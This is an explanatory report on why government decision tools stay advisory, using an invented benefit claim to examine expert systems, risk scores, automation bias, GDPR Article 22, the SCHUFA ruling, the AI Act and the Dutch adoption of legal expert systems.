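# Why government decision tools stay advisory, and how organisations shape their effect

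## What is an advisory tool, and where does it enter an official decision?

An advisory tool is software whose output an official may accept, change or ignore before making a decision. Dutch public bodies introduced early versions in the late 1980s and the 1990s (Groothuis, 2006, *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands*). Those programs applied the rules of a benefit scheme to the facts of a claim. Newer tools estimate how likely a child is to come to harm, or summarise a long case file in a page.

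*Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) defines an administrative decision as a legally binding decision on what is lawful for a specific person or firm in a specific case, such as a decision on a benefit, a building permit or a parole request. Courts make comparable decisions when they set bail or pass sentence. The official is whoever makes or signs the decision, whether a caseworker, supervisor, police officer or judge. Most public bodies keep such a person in charge for legal, political and technical reasons.

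### One claim from form to appeal

Maria, an invented claimant, lives alone with her small daughter and applies to her municipality for income support. The scheme has two rules. A single parent receives 1,400 euros a month minus earnings. The municipality may withhold 20% of the first month's payment if the claimant recently gave up paid work without good reason. Maria earns 500 euros a month as a cleaner, and in March she gave up a second job, evening shifts in a warehouse, because nobody could look after her daughter at night.

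The earnings rule is a closed norm. Once the official knows the facts, the rule fixes the result, which here is 900 euros. The rule about giving up work is an open norm, which requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a lack of childcare is a good reason. Even if it is not, the word "may" leaves the municipality free to pay in full. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, treats that word as a typical sign of discretion, along with standards such as "fit and proper person" and "public interest". In such cases the decision-maker also decides how much weight to give each circumstance.

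Maria fills in an online form and uploads her payslips. Jonas, a caseworker, checks the form and types the facts into the municipality's program. He answers yes to a question about whether the claimant has given up paid work in the past six months. The program subtracts 500 from 1,400, takes off 20% and proposes 720 euros for the first month. It has no question about childcare. Jonas can accept the figure, or he can ring Maria, hear about the night shifts and pay her 900 euros. Paying her 900 euros would be an override, a decision that departs from what the tool proposed.

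The municipality then sends Maria a letter with its decision. Groothuis notes that Dutch law requires a public body to have grounds for its decision and to state them in the decision itself. Most democracies have a similar duty. Maria can ask for an internal review, in which another municipal official re-examines the case, and can then appeal to a court. The internal review is a post-hoc check, meaning a review that takes place after the tool has produced its output or after someone has drafted or issued the decision. Another example is a supervisor reading a sample of letters before they go out.

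Software can enter at every step. The Ombudsman's guide lists systems that make a decision, recommend one, supply the relevant law, write summaries or preliminary assessments, and collect facts from other databases. Spread over Maria's claim, the possibilities look like this:

| Step | What a tool can do | Who can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Fill in fields from payroll or population records | Maria, by correcting the form |
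| Data entry | Read figures from payslips, flag a missing document | Jonas, or Maria if he contacts her |
| Tool's output | Calculate the amount, propose a decision, estimate the risk of overpayment | Jonas |
| Official's judgement | List the factors to weigh, show the law and earlier cases | Jonas or his supervisor |
| Letter with reasons | Draft the text | Jonas or his supervisor, until the letter goes out |
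| Internal review | Summarise the file, repeat the calculation | The reviewing official |
| Appeal | Summarise the file, find similar judgments | The judge |

Data entry can involve legal judgement. When Jonas records whether Maria "gave up" her job or the warehouse ended her contract, he is making a legal classification. If he ticks the wrong box, the program will calculate the wrong amount even though its arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer who runs it again on the same entries will get the same result. Review can also raise a legal question where a statute lets the system itself decide and lets an official replace its decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), guidance for those who commission Australian federal legislation, tells them to consider whether the replacement decision is itself open to review on its merits.

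### Expert systems, risk scores and language models

The program on Jonas's screen is an expert system, which applies written rules to facts that a user enters and proposes a conclusion. Groothuis describes a real expert system, MR-ABW, which about a fifth of Dutch municipalities used for general assistance, the Dutch benefit of last resort. It had a database of statutes, local regulations and case law, an interface that displayed questions for the caseworker, and a reasoning mechanism that applied the stored rules to the answers. The program showed an intermediate conclusion after each answer, then sent a draft report and a draft decision to a word processor, where the caseworker could edit them or print them unchanged. An expert system always produces the same conclusion from the same entries, and a person with access to the rules can trace how. In Maria's case, Jonas enters "single parent"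 and "earnings 500 euros", and the program proposes 900 euros a month, before any reduction.

A risk score is an estimate, based on past cases, of how likely an event is in a new case. Developers take old files with known outcomes, fit a statistical model that gives each recorded feature a weight, and apply the weights to the new file. If the event followed in about 12 of every 100 past cases with similar features, a well-fitted model will give the new case a score near 12%. No legal conclusion follows from that number. Someone has to choose the score at which the office acts, and a case scored at 12% would lead to action in an office that acts at 10% but not in one that acts at 20%. For example, when someone calls a child protection hotline about a neglected child, the call-taker's screen may show a 12% chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The call-taker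 then decides whether to send an investigator.

Language models learn from very large collections of writing to predict which words come next, and they use this to produce text. Officials use them to summarise files or draft letters. The output need not follow a rule that anyone wrote down, and it may leave out a fact or add one that is not in the file. Omissions are awkward to check for, because the sure way to find one is to read the file that the summary was supposed to save the official from reading. For example, Jonas gives the model Maria's forty-page file and asks for a half-page summary, which mentions the warehouse job but omits the childcare.

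Systems in use often combine techniques. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) describes a Danish farm subsidy system that combines image recognition and machine learning with a rule-based expert system.

### Advising, setting a default, deciding

Tools that produce their output in the same way can still affect a case differently. Roehl orders systems on a scale: some gather and present data, some also suggest a decision, and some decide without an official. It helps to add a category between suggesting and deciding for defaults, which are outcomes that stand unless an official acts to change them.

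Suppose the program has produced its 720 euros. If it advises, the figure appears on the screen and no money moves until Jonas enters an amount. If it sets a default, Maria receives 720 euros on Friday unless Jonas intervenes by Thursday. If it decides, the letter goes out at once and Jonas never sees the claim. The calculation is the same in all three cases, but what happens if Jonas does nothing is different.

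One system can work in more than one of these ways. According to Roehl and Crompvoets, Danish systems for sickness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation issue 70 to 80% of decisions without an official, and pass cases to a public servant when they are complex or lack essential data. MR-ABW advised on the benefit, but its draft letter worked more like a default, because printing it unchanged took less effort than rewriting it. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes a software "robot" in Swedish social assistance that takes over parts of the investigation and submits a proposed decision, which a social worker may review. Whether the proposal is advice or a default depends on what happens if nobody reviews it.

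### On paper and in practice

A tool that the manual describes as advisory may in practice determine the outcome. If Jonas has ninety seconds per claim, sees the proposed amount but not the payslips, and needs a supervisor's signature only when he overrides the tool, he will sign nearly everything. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Wagner and colleagues on officials who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case, and adds that people may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

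British data protection law tries to cover this situation. Under rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects that involvement to come from a person who understands the system and its limits, considers the relevant facts, and has the authority to alter the outcome, according to its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). That person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Entering the data does not count, and neither does checking occasional cases, because the remaining cases get no human attention. In the accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) points to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

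The name on a decision letter does not reliably show what part a tool played in the decision. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), when an Australian statute authorises a system to make decisions, drafters must still nominate a natural person as the decision-maker. The nomination identifies who is accountable for the decision, but not who, if anyone, considered it.

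Conversely, a compulsory tool can have no effect. The municipality could require Jonas to open a fraud risk score for every claim. He might make up his mind first and open the score afterwards to complete the form. The score might only confirm what he would have done anyway, or it might indicate a home visit when the office has nobody to send. In each case, the log would show full compliance, but he would have made the same decisions without the score.

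Officials can also steer a tool through what they enter into it. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) borrow an argument from Michel Crozier, a theorist of bureaucracy, that strict rules move discretion to the places where it is still unclear how they apply. Jonas's tick box is one such place. If he thinks the 20% cut is unfair, he can answer that Maria did not give up her job, and the program will propose 900 euros. That may well be improper, and it would leave no override in the records.

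Researchers have names for several ways officials respond to advice. Automation bias means accepting a tool's output despite available information showing that it is wrong, as when Jonas approves an amount that the payslip on his desk contradicts. The term sometimes covers any tendency to follow computers, but following correct advice is not an error. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an output because it comes from a tool, when the official would have accepted the same figure from a colleague. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches what the official already believes, including stereotypes, as when Jonas accepts the proposed cut for claimants he thinks are work-shy and overrides it for the rest. The rate of agreement between official and tool cannot distinguish these patterns from good judgement, because an official who agrees 95% of the time may be careless or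 may have a tool that is right 95% of the time.

Jonas's ninety seconds and the supervisor's signature are part of the tool's organisational embedding, which is the training, procedures, workload, supervision and norms within which people use it. Saxena and colleagues' *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) treats human discretion, bureaucratic processes and the algorithm as three elements that affect one another. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes one of these interactions, in which an agency's processes shape both how it trains its staff and how well an algorithm fits into their daily work.

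### What makes a decision better

Decision quality has four measures: legal correctness, proper reasoning, consistency with decisions in similar cases, and good results. Roehl quotes the legal scholar Peter Cane, for whom good administration includes following the law, "having and giving good reasons for decisions", and acting fairly and consistently. Results fit less easily among legal standards like these. The thesis *Automated, Administrative Decision-Making and Good Administration* observes that few people judge driving only by whether the driver obeys traffic law, and that legislatures and higher levels of government often define the effects an agency should aim for. For Maria's municipality, the aim might be for families to keep their homes.

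Each measure needs its own count, because a decision can do well on one and badly on another. A correct amount can arrive in a letter that nobody understands. An expert system with a wrongly coded rule will treat like cases alike but get them all wrong. A lawful and well-explained payment can come too late to stop an eviction.

A tool can also change many decisions without improving the overall results. Suppose that 100 households apply for a grant to clear rent arrears. All of them qualify, and any household refused the grant will lose its home. The households form 50 pairs, and the two households in each pair have identical circumstances. Without a tool, officials wrongly refuse 20 households, each from a different pair, and give no reason in the refusal letters. With the tool, they grant 10 of those 20 claims but refuse 10 others that they would have granted, each from a different pair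 in which both households would have received the grant. The tool has changed 20 decisions out of 100, but there are still 20 unlawful refusals, 20 letters without a reason, 20 pairs of like cases with unlike outcomes, and 20 households that lose their homes.

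## Why do public bodies leave the final decision to an official?

Some public bodies have already taken officials out of most decisions. *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat*, a 2018 article by van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis on using algorithms to apply the law, reports that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions on its own in 2014. It also reports that the Dutch tax authority's computers settle 90% of the 11 million income tax returns the authority handles each year. Maria's municipality could likewise let its program pay her without waiting for Jonas. The arguments for keeping an official are based on the wording of the law, missing facts, responsibility and public acceptance, and each fits some decisions better than others.

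### Rules that leave room for judgement

One argument starts from the difference between closed and open norms. Maria's earnings rule is closed, so a programmer can turn it into a subtraction. The rule about giving up work "without good reason" is open, and harder to program because nobody can list in advance all the reasons people have for leaving a job. The programmer might include childcare, illness and unsafe conditions but miss a claimant who quit to nurse a dying neighbour. Adding a box for "other good reason" doesn't help much, since somebody still has to decide what belongs in it.

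Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe the same divide. Some statutes have an if/then structure that designers can easily translate into decision trees, while others only name the interests an official must weigh. They trace what happened at large Dutch agencies whose law had, or came to have, an if/then structure. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through a program that has taken over much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases, and the remaining staff design systems, manage production or deal with questions and objections.

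Student grants went through all three stages, with the advisory tool as a step towards full automation. At first, officials decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough to qualify. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, rang students to ask how they were doing, and once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s the grants department began installing computers, initially to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which reduced the officials' discretion. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. A 1986 statute specified the assessment in such detail that clerks only typed in the forms, and a person considered an application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered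 the data themselves.

Parliament changed the law on speeding fines at the same time as the technology changed. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, and a police officer, a prosecutor and sometimes a judge could consider the circumstances. Parliament then moved it to administrative law, with a fixed fine for each level of excess speed. Under the old system, a driver could get the fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law did not allow this.

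The Dutch cases weaken the argument from open norms, because a legislature can replace an open norm with a fixed rule. If it changed "without good reason" to "unless the claimant cares for a child under twelve", Maria's municipality would no longer need Jonas to apply the rule. The program would pay Maria in full and cut the payment of the man who had nursed his neighbour. So an open norm explains why the present law requires an official, but the legislature still has to decide whether the benefits of the official's judgement outweigh its drawbacks.

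That cost depends on scale. Bovens and Zouridis expect full automation mainly in centralised agencies with thousands of similar cases, and only where managers who want efficiency back the legal experts and system designers. Small independent offices face less pressure to automate. Once a system is in place, though, it creates further pressure to standardise the work and close the remaining norms. Groothuis describes a housing benefit scheme of the kind best suited to software. Its calculation rules were all closed norms, and a computer handled most claims alone.

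### Facts that the program does not have

Closed norms are not enough for full automation if the data are incomplete. Van Eck and colleagues explain that officials decided the other 23% of child benefit cases, either because risk rules required an extra check or because a case had an international side and the computer lacked the necessary data. In *More than a digital system*, Giest and Klievink (2022) cite a similar explanation from earlier research, that officials keep a role because applicants often do not fit the eligibility criteria.

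Agencies can obtain many missing facts without an official. When a Dutch couple register a birth, the municipality's record goes to the child benefit agency, whose system prepares a claim for the parents to confirm. This is a better way to get a date of birth than a telephone call. But no register records why Maria left the warehouse. Her municipality could add a question about childcare to the form, but the form would still have no question about the neighbour.

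If the program handled routine claims and sent only the unusual ones to Jonas, he would not see Maria's, because it looks routine. It shows one adult, one child, 500 euros of earnings and a yes in the box about giving up work. A program can flag an empty field or a strange value, but not a circumstance it has no field for.

Jonas can find out about the childcare only if he asks. If he has ninety seconds and no telephone number, he has only the information the program has. This argument therefore supports leaving the decision to an official only if the official has the time and the duty to make enquiries, rather than just signing off the result of an automated process.

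Officials also notice facts that should not affect their decisions. Bovens and Zouridis mention cases in which the head of the student grants department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

Public bodies also need people to correct the effects of errors that spread through linked data. Other agencies use income figures from the Dutch tax authority in their own decisions, and van Eck and colleagues report that a successful objection does not always undo the harm, because the linked systems do not always allow corrections to past data. Suppose the tax authority has recorded Maria's income as 5,000 euros too high. She objects and wins, but another agency has already cut one of her benefits because of the old figure, so someone at that agency needs the authority to reverse the cut.

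### Reasons, responsibility and blame

Maria is entitled to know why her first payment is 180 euros short, and to have somebody answer for it if the reason is bad. This doesn't necessarily require a caseworker like Jonas to make the final decision, because an expert system can list the rules it applied and a court can review its result. Bovens and Zouridis note that the Dutch administrative court rejected the interpretation of the law on students' travel expenses that designers had written into code. The court did this without a caseworker having to defend the individual decisions.

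Bovens and Zouridis conclude that accountability has to cover the people who design the systems. They propose that parliament review how agencies will turn new rules into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let citizens raise circumstances the software ignores. They also suggest a charter guaranteeing that a member of staff will assess a citizen's individual situation on request. In their view, large welfare states can no longer account for each decision individually. If they are right, the public body needs an official whom Maria can reach, but it doesn't need one in every case.

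A named official might still do some good before anything goes wrong. If Jonas expects to justify the cut to Maria, he may check it more carefully. That depends on whether anyone ever asks him to justify it.

A less flattering explanation for keeping Jonas is that he absorbs the blame. If the cut turns out to be unlawful, the supplier can say that its program only advised, and the municipality can say that Jonas should have checked. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples come from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is in benefit offices.

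In the student grants department of the early 1980s, officials were formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. This arrangement could have let the ministry blame them for the computer's mistakes. Bovens and Zouridis do not claim that the ministry kept the button for that reason, and such motives are hard to prove because no agency would write them down. A better check is to compare an official's powers with his liabilities. If Jonas answers for every wrong payment but cannot see the payslips and needs permission to override the program, the municipality has given him responsibility without control. Jonas can also shift blame by telling Maria that the computer decided. She may then find it harder to get an answer than if only a person or only a program had been involved.

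### Resistance from staff and the public

Officials may oppose automation because it threatens their jobs or because they regard judgement as the core of their profession. Citizens may want to talk to somebody. The Dutch student finance agency faced both kinds of discontent after 1986, when students complained in large numbers and employees disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Management responded in the mid-1990s with a reorganisation that paid more attention to students as customers, but it automated more of the process instead of giving decisions back to officials.

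Michigan went further than the Dutch agency and then partly retreated. Giest and Klievink studied MiDAS, a system the state introduced to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. About a third of the unemployment agency's staff who dealt directly with citizens lost their jobs. After criticism, the agency had to create new roles to oversee the system and its data.

These examples suggest that resistance more often changes how an agency automates than whether it does. This may not hold for courts or child protection. Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large "decision-making factories", and leave open whether work such as teaching, nursing and policing will change in the same way. A judge can also refuse a change in the job much more easily than a grants clerk can. For ordinary administrative decisions, resistance probably has most effect when it becomes law.

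### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has invoked the right.

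The prohibition has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The second exception is the realistic one for a benefit office, because Maria has no contract with her municipality and consent means little when someone needs the money. The Court says the safeguards in the authorising law must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to put one's point of view and to challenge the decision. The organisation must also use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. A public body can therefore comply either by having an official who really decides, or by relying on a statute that permits automation and gives the citizen access to an official afterwards.

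SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to its business partners. The dispute arose when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ in the case name, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its partners, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

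The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is low. The Court of Justice reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation and avoid the duty to explain the logic behind it, while the bank generally lacks the information to explain it.

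Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the recipient uses it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks do. A bank that granted half of the low-scoring applications after looking at payslips would be a different case. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

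The closest parallel for public bodies is a score from an outside supplier. Suppose a firm sells Maria's municipality a fraud score, and officials stop payment in nearly every case where the score is high. Under the Court's reasoning, the score itself could be a decision, even though an official signs each stop. The position is less clear if the municipality builds and runs the model itself, because the Court was concerned about a gap between two organisations, and here one organisation holds both the model and the file. The question may then be only whether the official had a real part in the decision.

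Under this test, even a careful official draws strongly on an accurate score, because they will nearly always follow it. That high rate of agreement will count against an agency that wants to show that its tool only advises, so the agency needs evidence of what officials examined.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, a working paper of April 2026, kept the prohibition at the request of several member states. It added a clarification for contracts, under which automation can be "necessary" even if a person could have made the decision. This clarification would matter more to banks than to benefit offices. In *The Digital Omnibus*,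 EDRi welcomed the retreat as a sign that policymakers were listening to critics, including data protection authorities and academics. This is some evidence that organised resistance had an effect, although it comes from one of the organisations that resisted.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a change.

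### The AI Act, Britain and Germany

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that public authorities use to assess entitlement to benefits, and others used in policing, migration and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

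Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. If another law permits the automation, an agency could comply by having a team monitor the system and step in when necessary. Many older tools also fall outside the Act, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. This exclusion probably covers Jonas's expert system, but it does not cover a fraud score trained on past claims.

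None of these duties binds public bodies yet. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists high-risk systems intended for public authorities separately. For systems already on the market, the original Act gave those authorities and their suppliers until 2 August 2030 to comply.

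Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets the test of meaningful human involvement and changes what happens when a decision fails it. Such a decision used to be unlawful unless an exception applied. Now an organisation may generally make one if it informs the person and lets him or her comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, so an agency that decides disability benefits has less freedom to automate than one that issues parking permits.

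German law comes closest to the argument from open norms. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act took effect in 2017. As van Eck and colleagues summarise it, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The words "may withhold" in Maria's scheme give discretion. A margin of judgement is room to decide whether a vague condition applies, with only limited review by a court. The Act also addresses missing facts by requiring an authority that uses automation to consider relevant circumstances that the person reports and that the automated procedure would not have found. Germany's tax and social security codes instead allow full automation when nothing about the case gives reason for an official to handle it.

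Dutch law was more permissive. According to Groothuis, the former Dutch privacy act allowed automated decisions if the agency provided suitable safeguards, such as letting the person give their view. This helps explain how Dutch agencies could automate so much so early.

If Maria's program paid her 720 euros and no official had looked at her claim, the results would differ:

| Rule | Result for the automatic payment of 720 euros |
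|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Unlawful unless a statute authorises it and provides safeguards |
| Article 14 AI Act | Probably irrelevant, because the program applies rules that people wrote |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Lawful under data protection law if Maria gets the required safeguards and the program uses no specially protected data |
| Section 35a, if it governed her claim | Unlawful even with an authorising statute, because "may withhold" gives discretion |

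Section 35a would also bar a program that always paid the full 900 euros, because choosing never to cut the payment is a use of discretion. The legislature would have to abolish the cut or make it compulsory before a program could make the decision.

### Automatic approvals and human refusals

Some public bodies let software make favourable findings but leave every refusal to an official. Canada's immigration department began using this method for online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and in 2022 extended it to visitor visa applications from outside Canada generally. The software identifies straightforward applications using rules that the department derived partly from past decisions. It can approve these applicants' eligibility, meaning that they meet the conditions for a visit, but an officer still checks for grounds for refusal, such as a criminal record, before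 issuing the visa. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The department says the software never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

The difference makes legal sense because a refused applicant needs reasons and may go to court, whereas an applicant who gets a visa has nothing to challenge. Out of a similar concern with harm, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making lets federal departments fully automate decisions with little or moderate impact but requires a person to make the final decision at the higher impact levels.

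Missing facts also matter more for refusals. Software can approve an application once it has enough facts to satisfy the conditions, but a fair refusal requires ruling out any further fact that could help the applicant. Maria's municipality could use the same approach by paying 900 euros automatically whenever the claimant has kept her job, and sending every proposed cut to Jonas. He would then see fewer claims and might have time to ring her. Michigan did the opposite when it automated fraud accusations, as did Australia when it automated unlawful welfare debts under its Robodebt scheme.

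Automatic approval still affects the people who do not get it, because their cases take longer. If officers were too suspicious of some group in the past, rules derived from those officers' decisions may keep sending members of that group to the slower queue. Nobody has refused them, so they have no decision to challenge.

Automated approval also changes the mix of applications that officers see. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants deserve a visa. The software correctly approves 500 of them, and officers receive the remaining 500 applications. Only 300 of those deserve approval, so the share of deserving applications has fallen from 80% to 60%. Officers who notice this may become more sceptical of every file they receive, even though the software made no recommendation on any of them. Wrong approvals are harder to find than wrong refusals because the people who receive them do not complain,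 so an agency has to check a random sample of approvals.

### The case for removing the official

Officials with discretion can treat similar people very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the American legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions across officials and judges. Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The Dutch student who arrived by car and the girl who could sew faced the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Van Eck and colleagues, automation frees decisions from officials' prejudices and moods and makes them more predictable. On this view, allowing officials to override a tool mostly lets their moods affect decisions again.

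Citing an audit of Dutch files, Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy, where officials rely on a program that covers only part of the task, may be the worst of the three types. If so, the usual compromise of keeping both the program and the official could be worse than using either alone.

One reply is that equal treatment can still be wrong. Software could give every Colombian applicant in Miami the same chance, but somebody would have to decide whether it should follow the first judge, the second or neither. It would then repeat any mistake in every case. Bovens and Zouridis also argue that a rigid system is arbitrary in its own way, because it ignores differences that ought to matter. Two drivers who pass the same camera at the same speed get the same fine, even if only one of them had a sign to read.

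Even after automation, people whom the public rarely sees still have discretion. Van Eck and colleagues describe a group of developers at the Dutch fines agency who propose changes to its systems. They have no formal power to decide, but in practice they steer much of the development. In agencies like this, system designers choose which databases to connect and which gaps in the legislation to repair or accept. A designer's bad choice affects more people than a caseworker's bias because it applies to every case, but it is also easier to correct once found.

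Supporters of automation can accept most of this and still remove Jonas from the decision. They can publish the code, add a hardship clause and give Maria the right to a human decision if she objects. Their disagreement with supporters of advisory tools is then about whether Jonas must notice a mistake before the money goes out or Maria must notice it and complain.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 wrong cuts in 10,000 claims. If the municipality issues them automatically and 10% of those claimants object successfully, 900 wrong cuts remain. If officials check every claim first and catch 30% of the wrong cuts, 700 remain. But if the officials also wrongly cut the payments of 250 people whom the program would have paid correctly, the total rises to 950, slightly worse than without the officials. With 100 such mistakes, the total would be 800, and the officials would be worth keeping. Critics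 who say that human oversight does not work are in effect claiming that officials catch close to none of the 1,000.

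## Why are some tools adopted and others dropped, even after good test results?

Officials can follow or override a tool only after their public body has decided to use it, and good test results may not persuade that body. Dutch municipalities rejected an expert system that had done well in several studies. About a decade later, many of them were using programs that did the same job in much the same way.

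### Tessec and the MR systems

Developers built Tessec in the 1980s to help municipal officials apply the General Assistance Act, the Dutch law on benefits of last resort. Svensson (2002) reports that several studies showed it could improve decisions under the Act, but municipalities did not adopt it and its development stopped. By about 2000, a new series of programs on the market, the MR systems, performed the same tasks and were widely used. One of them, MR-ABW, drafts a decision from a caseworker's answers.

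Groothuis cites two works on Tessec, a 1989 book by Nieuwenhuis and a 1991 conference paper by De Bakker and Wassink, for their laboratory experiments. In a laboratory, researchers can give officials the same cases with and without a program and compare their answers with those of legal experts. This can show whether the program helps someone who has a complete file and time to concentrate, but it is a poor way to find out whether a caseworker with a full waiting room will answer twenty questions about each claim, or who will update the rules when the law changes.

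Municipalities adopted the MR systems before researchers had studied them in the field. MR-ABW was already in daily use when Groothuis audited a sample of one municipality's decisions from 1999 and found errors in them. As far as she knew, nobody had previously studied the extensive use of expert systems for complex legal work in government offices. The municipalities that bought the program therefore cannot have relied on much evidence of how such systems performed in offices like theirs.

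### A changed attitude to legislation

Svensson attributes both outcomes to a shift in attitude towards the role of legislation during the 1990s, which made legal expert systems easier to accept. In a book chapter from the same year, *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making* (Svensson, 2002), he names three factors that promoted their use in social assistance: the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials, and closer scrutiny of their offices.

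Suppose Jonas had worked in 1985, in an office that treated the statute as a framework and expected caseworkers to fit each payment to the family. He would have paid Maria in full without much thought, and a program that proposed a 20% cut would have been a nuisance. If he had worked in 1999, in an office where auditors compared files with the statute, his manager might have treated an unexplained full payment as an error and welcomed a program that made Jonas go through the conditions one by one.

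If so, Tessec would have scored highly in both years in an experiment that measures how closely officials follow the statute, but only the office of 1999 would have seen that score as a reason to buy it.

Each of Svensson's three factors could have encouraged adoption. National rules let a supplier sell one program to many municipalities. Benefit caseworkers have less power than judges or doctors to refuse a tool that narrows their judgement. When decisions are scrutinised, managers can use a record of which questions the caseworker answered and how. Municipal offices adopted expert systems despite objections from legal scholars and social scientists, some of which Svensson considers valid.

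### Hardware, workload and suppliers

Tessec and the MR systems were so similar that differences in function can hardly explain why only one of them failed. But they reached the market at different times, and much besides the attitude to legislation changed in Dutch municipal offices between the 1980s and 2000. Any of those other changes could have mattered as much.

A shortage of suitable computers may well have held Tessec back in small municipalities, whereas MR-ABW could run on an ordinary personal computer or an office network. But this problem did not hold back legal expert systems everywhere. The Dutch planning ministry developed its housing benefit system in the late 1980s and ran it on a mainframe connected to personal computers. Schmidt and Van Besouw's *AI-Tools, Politics and Legal Theory*, an undated paper that cites work from 1992, describes a licensing system called JES that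 was already in full operation and ran under Microsoft Windows.

JES also shows how workload can lead an agency to adopt a tool. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch national public works agency, issued licences to discharge waste water into surface waters. Technical experts granted most of them alone, partly by copying earlier licences, and sometimes got the law wrong. The agency's lawyers had no time to check every licence, and spending limits prevented the agency from hiring more lawyers. So the agency helped to develop JES, a program that presented the questions on the application form, determined whether the agency could grant the licence, and produced a text ready to print and sign. The lawyers first sorted the applications, kept the complex ones for themselves and left the standard ones to JES.

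The developers made choices that had little to do with test accuracy. They began with a small part of the law so that users could see results early, and they left out exceptions that experts said hardly ever occurred. Schmidt and Van Besouw believe that the early results and user-friendly design helped staff accept the system.

But besides easing workload, Rijkswaterstaat wanted a uniform policy, because its regions had come to grant licences differently. This wish for equal treatment under one set of rules resembles the attitude that Svensson describes, so JES supports both explanations. Workload can explain the Dutch municipalities' change of mind only if it rose between Tessec and the MR systems, or if managers became less able to deal with it by hiring.

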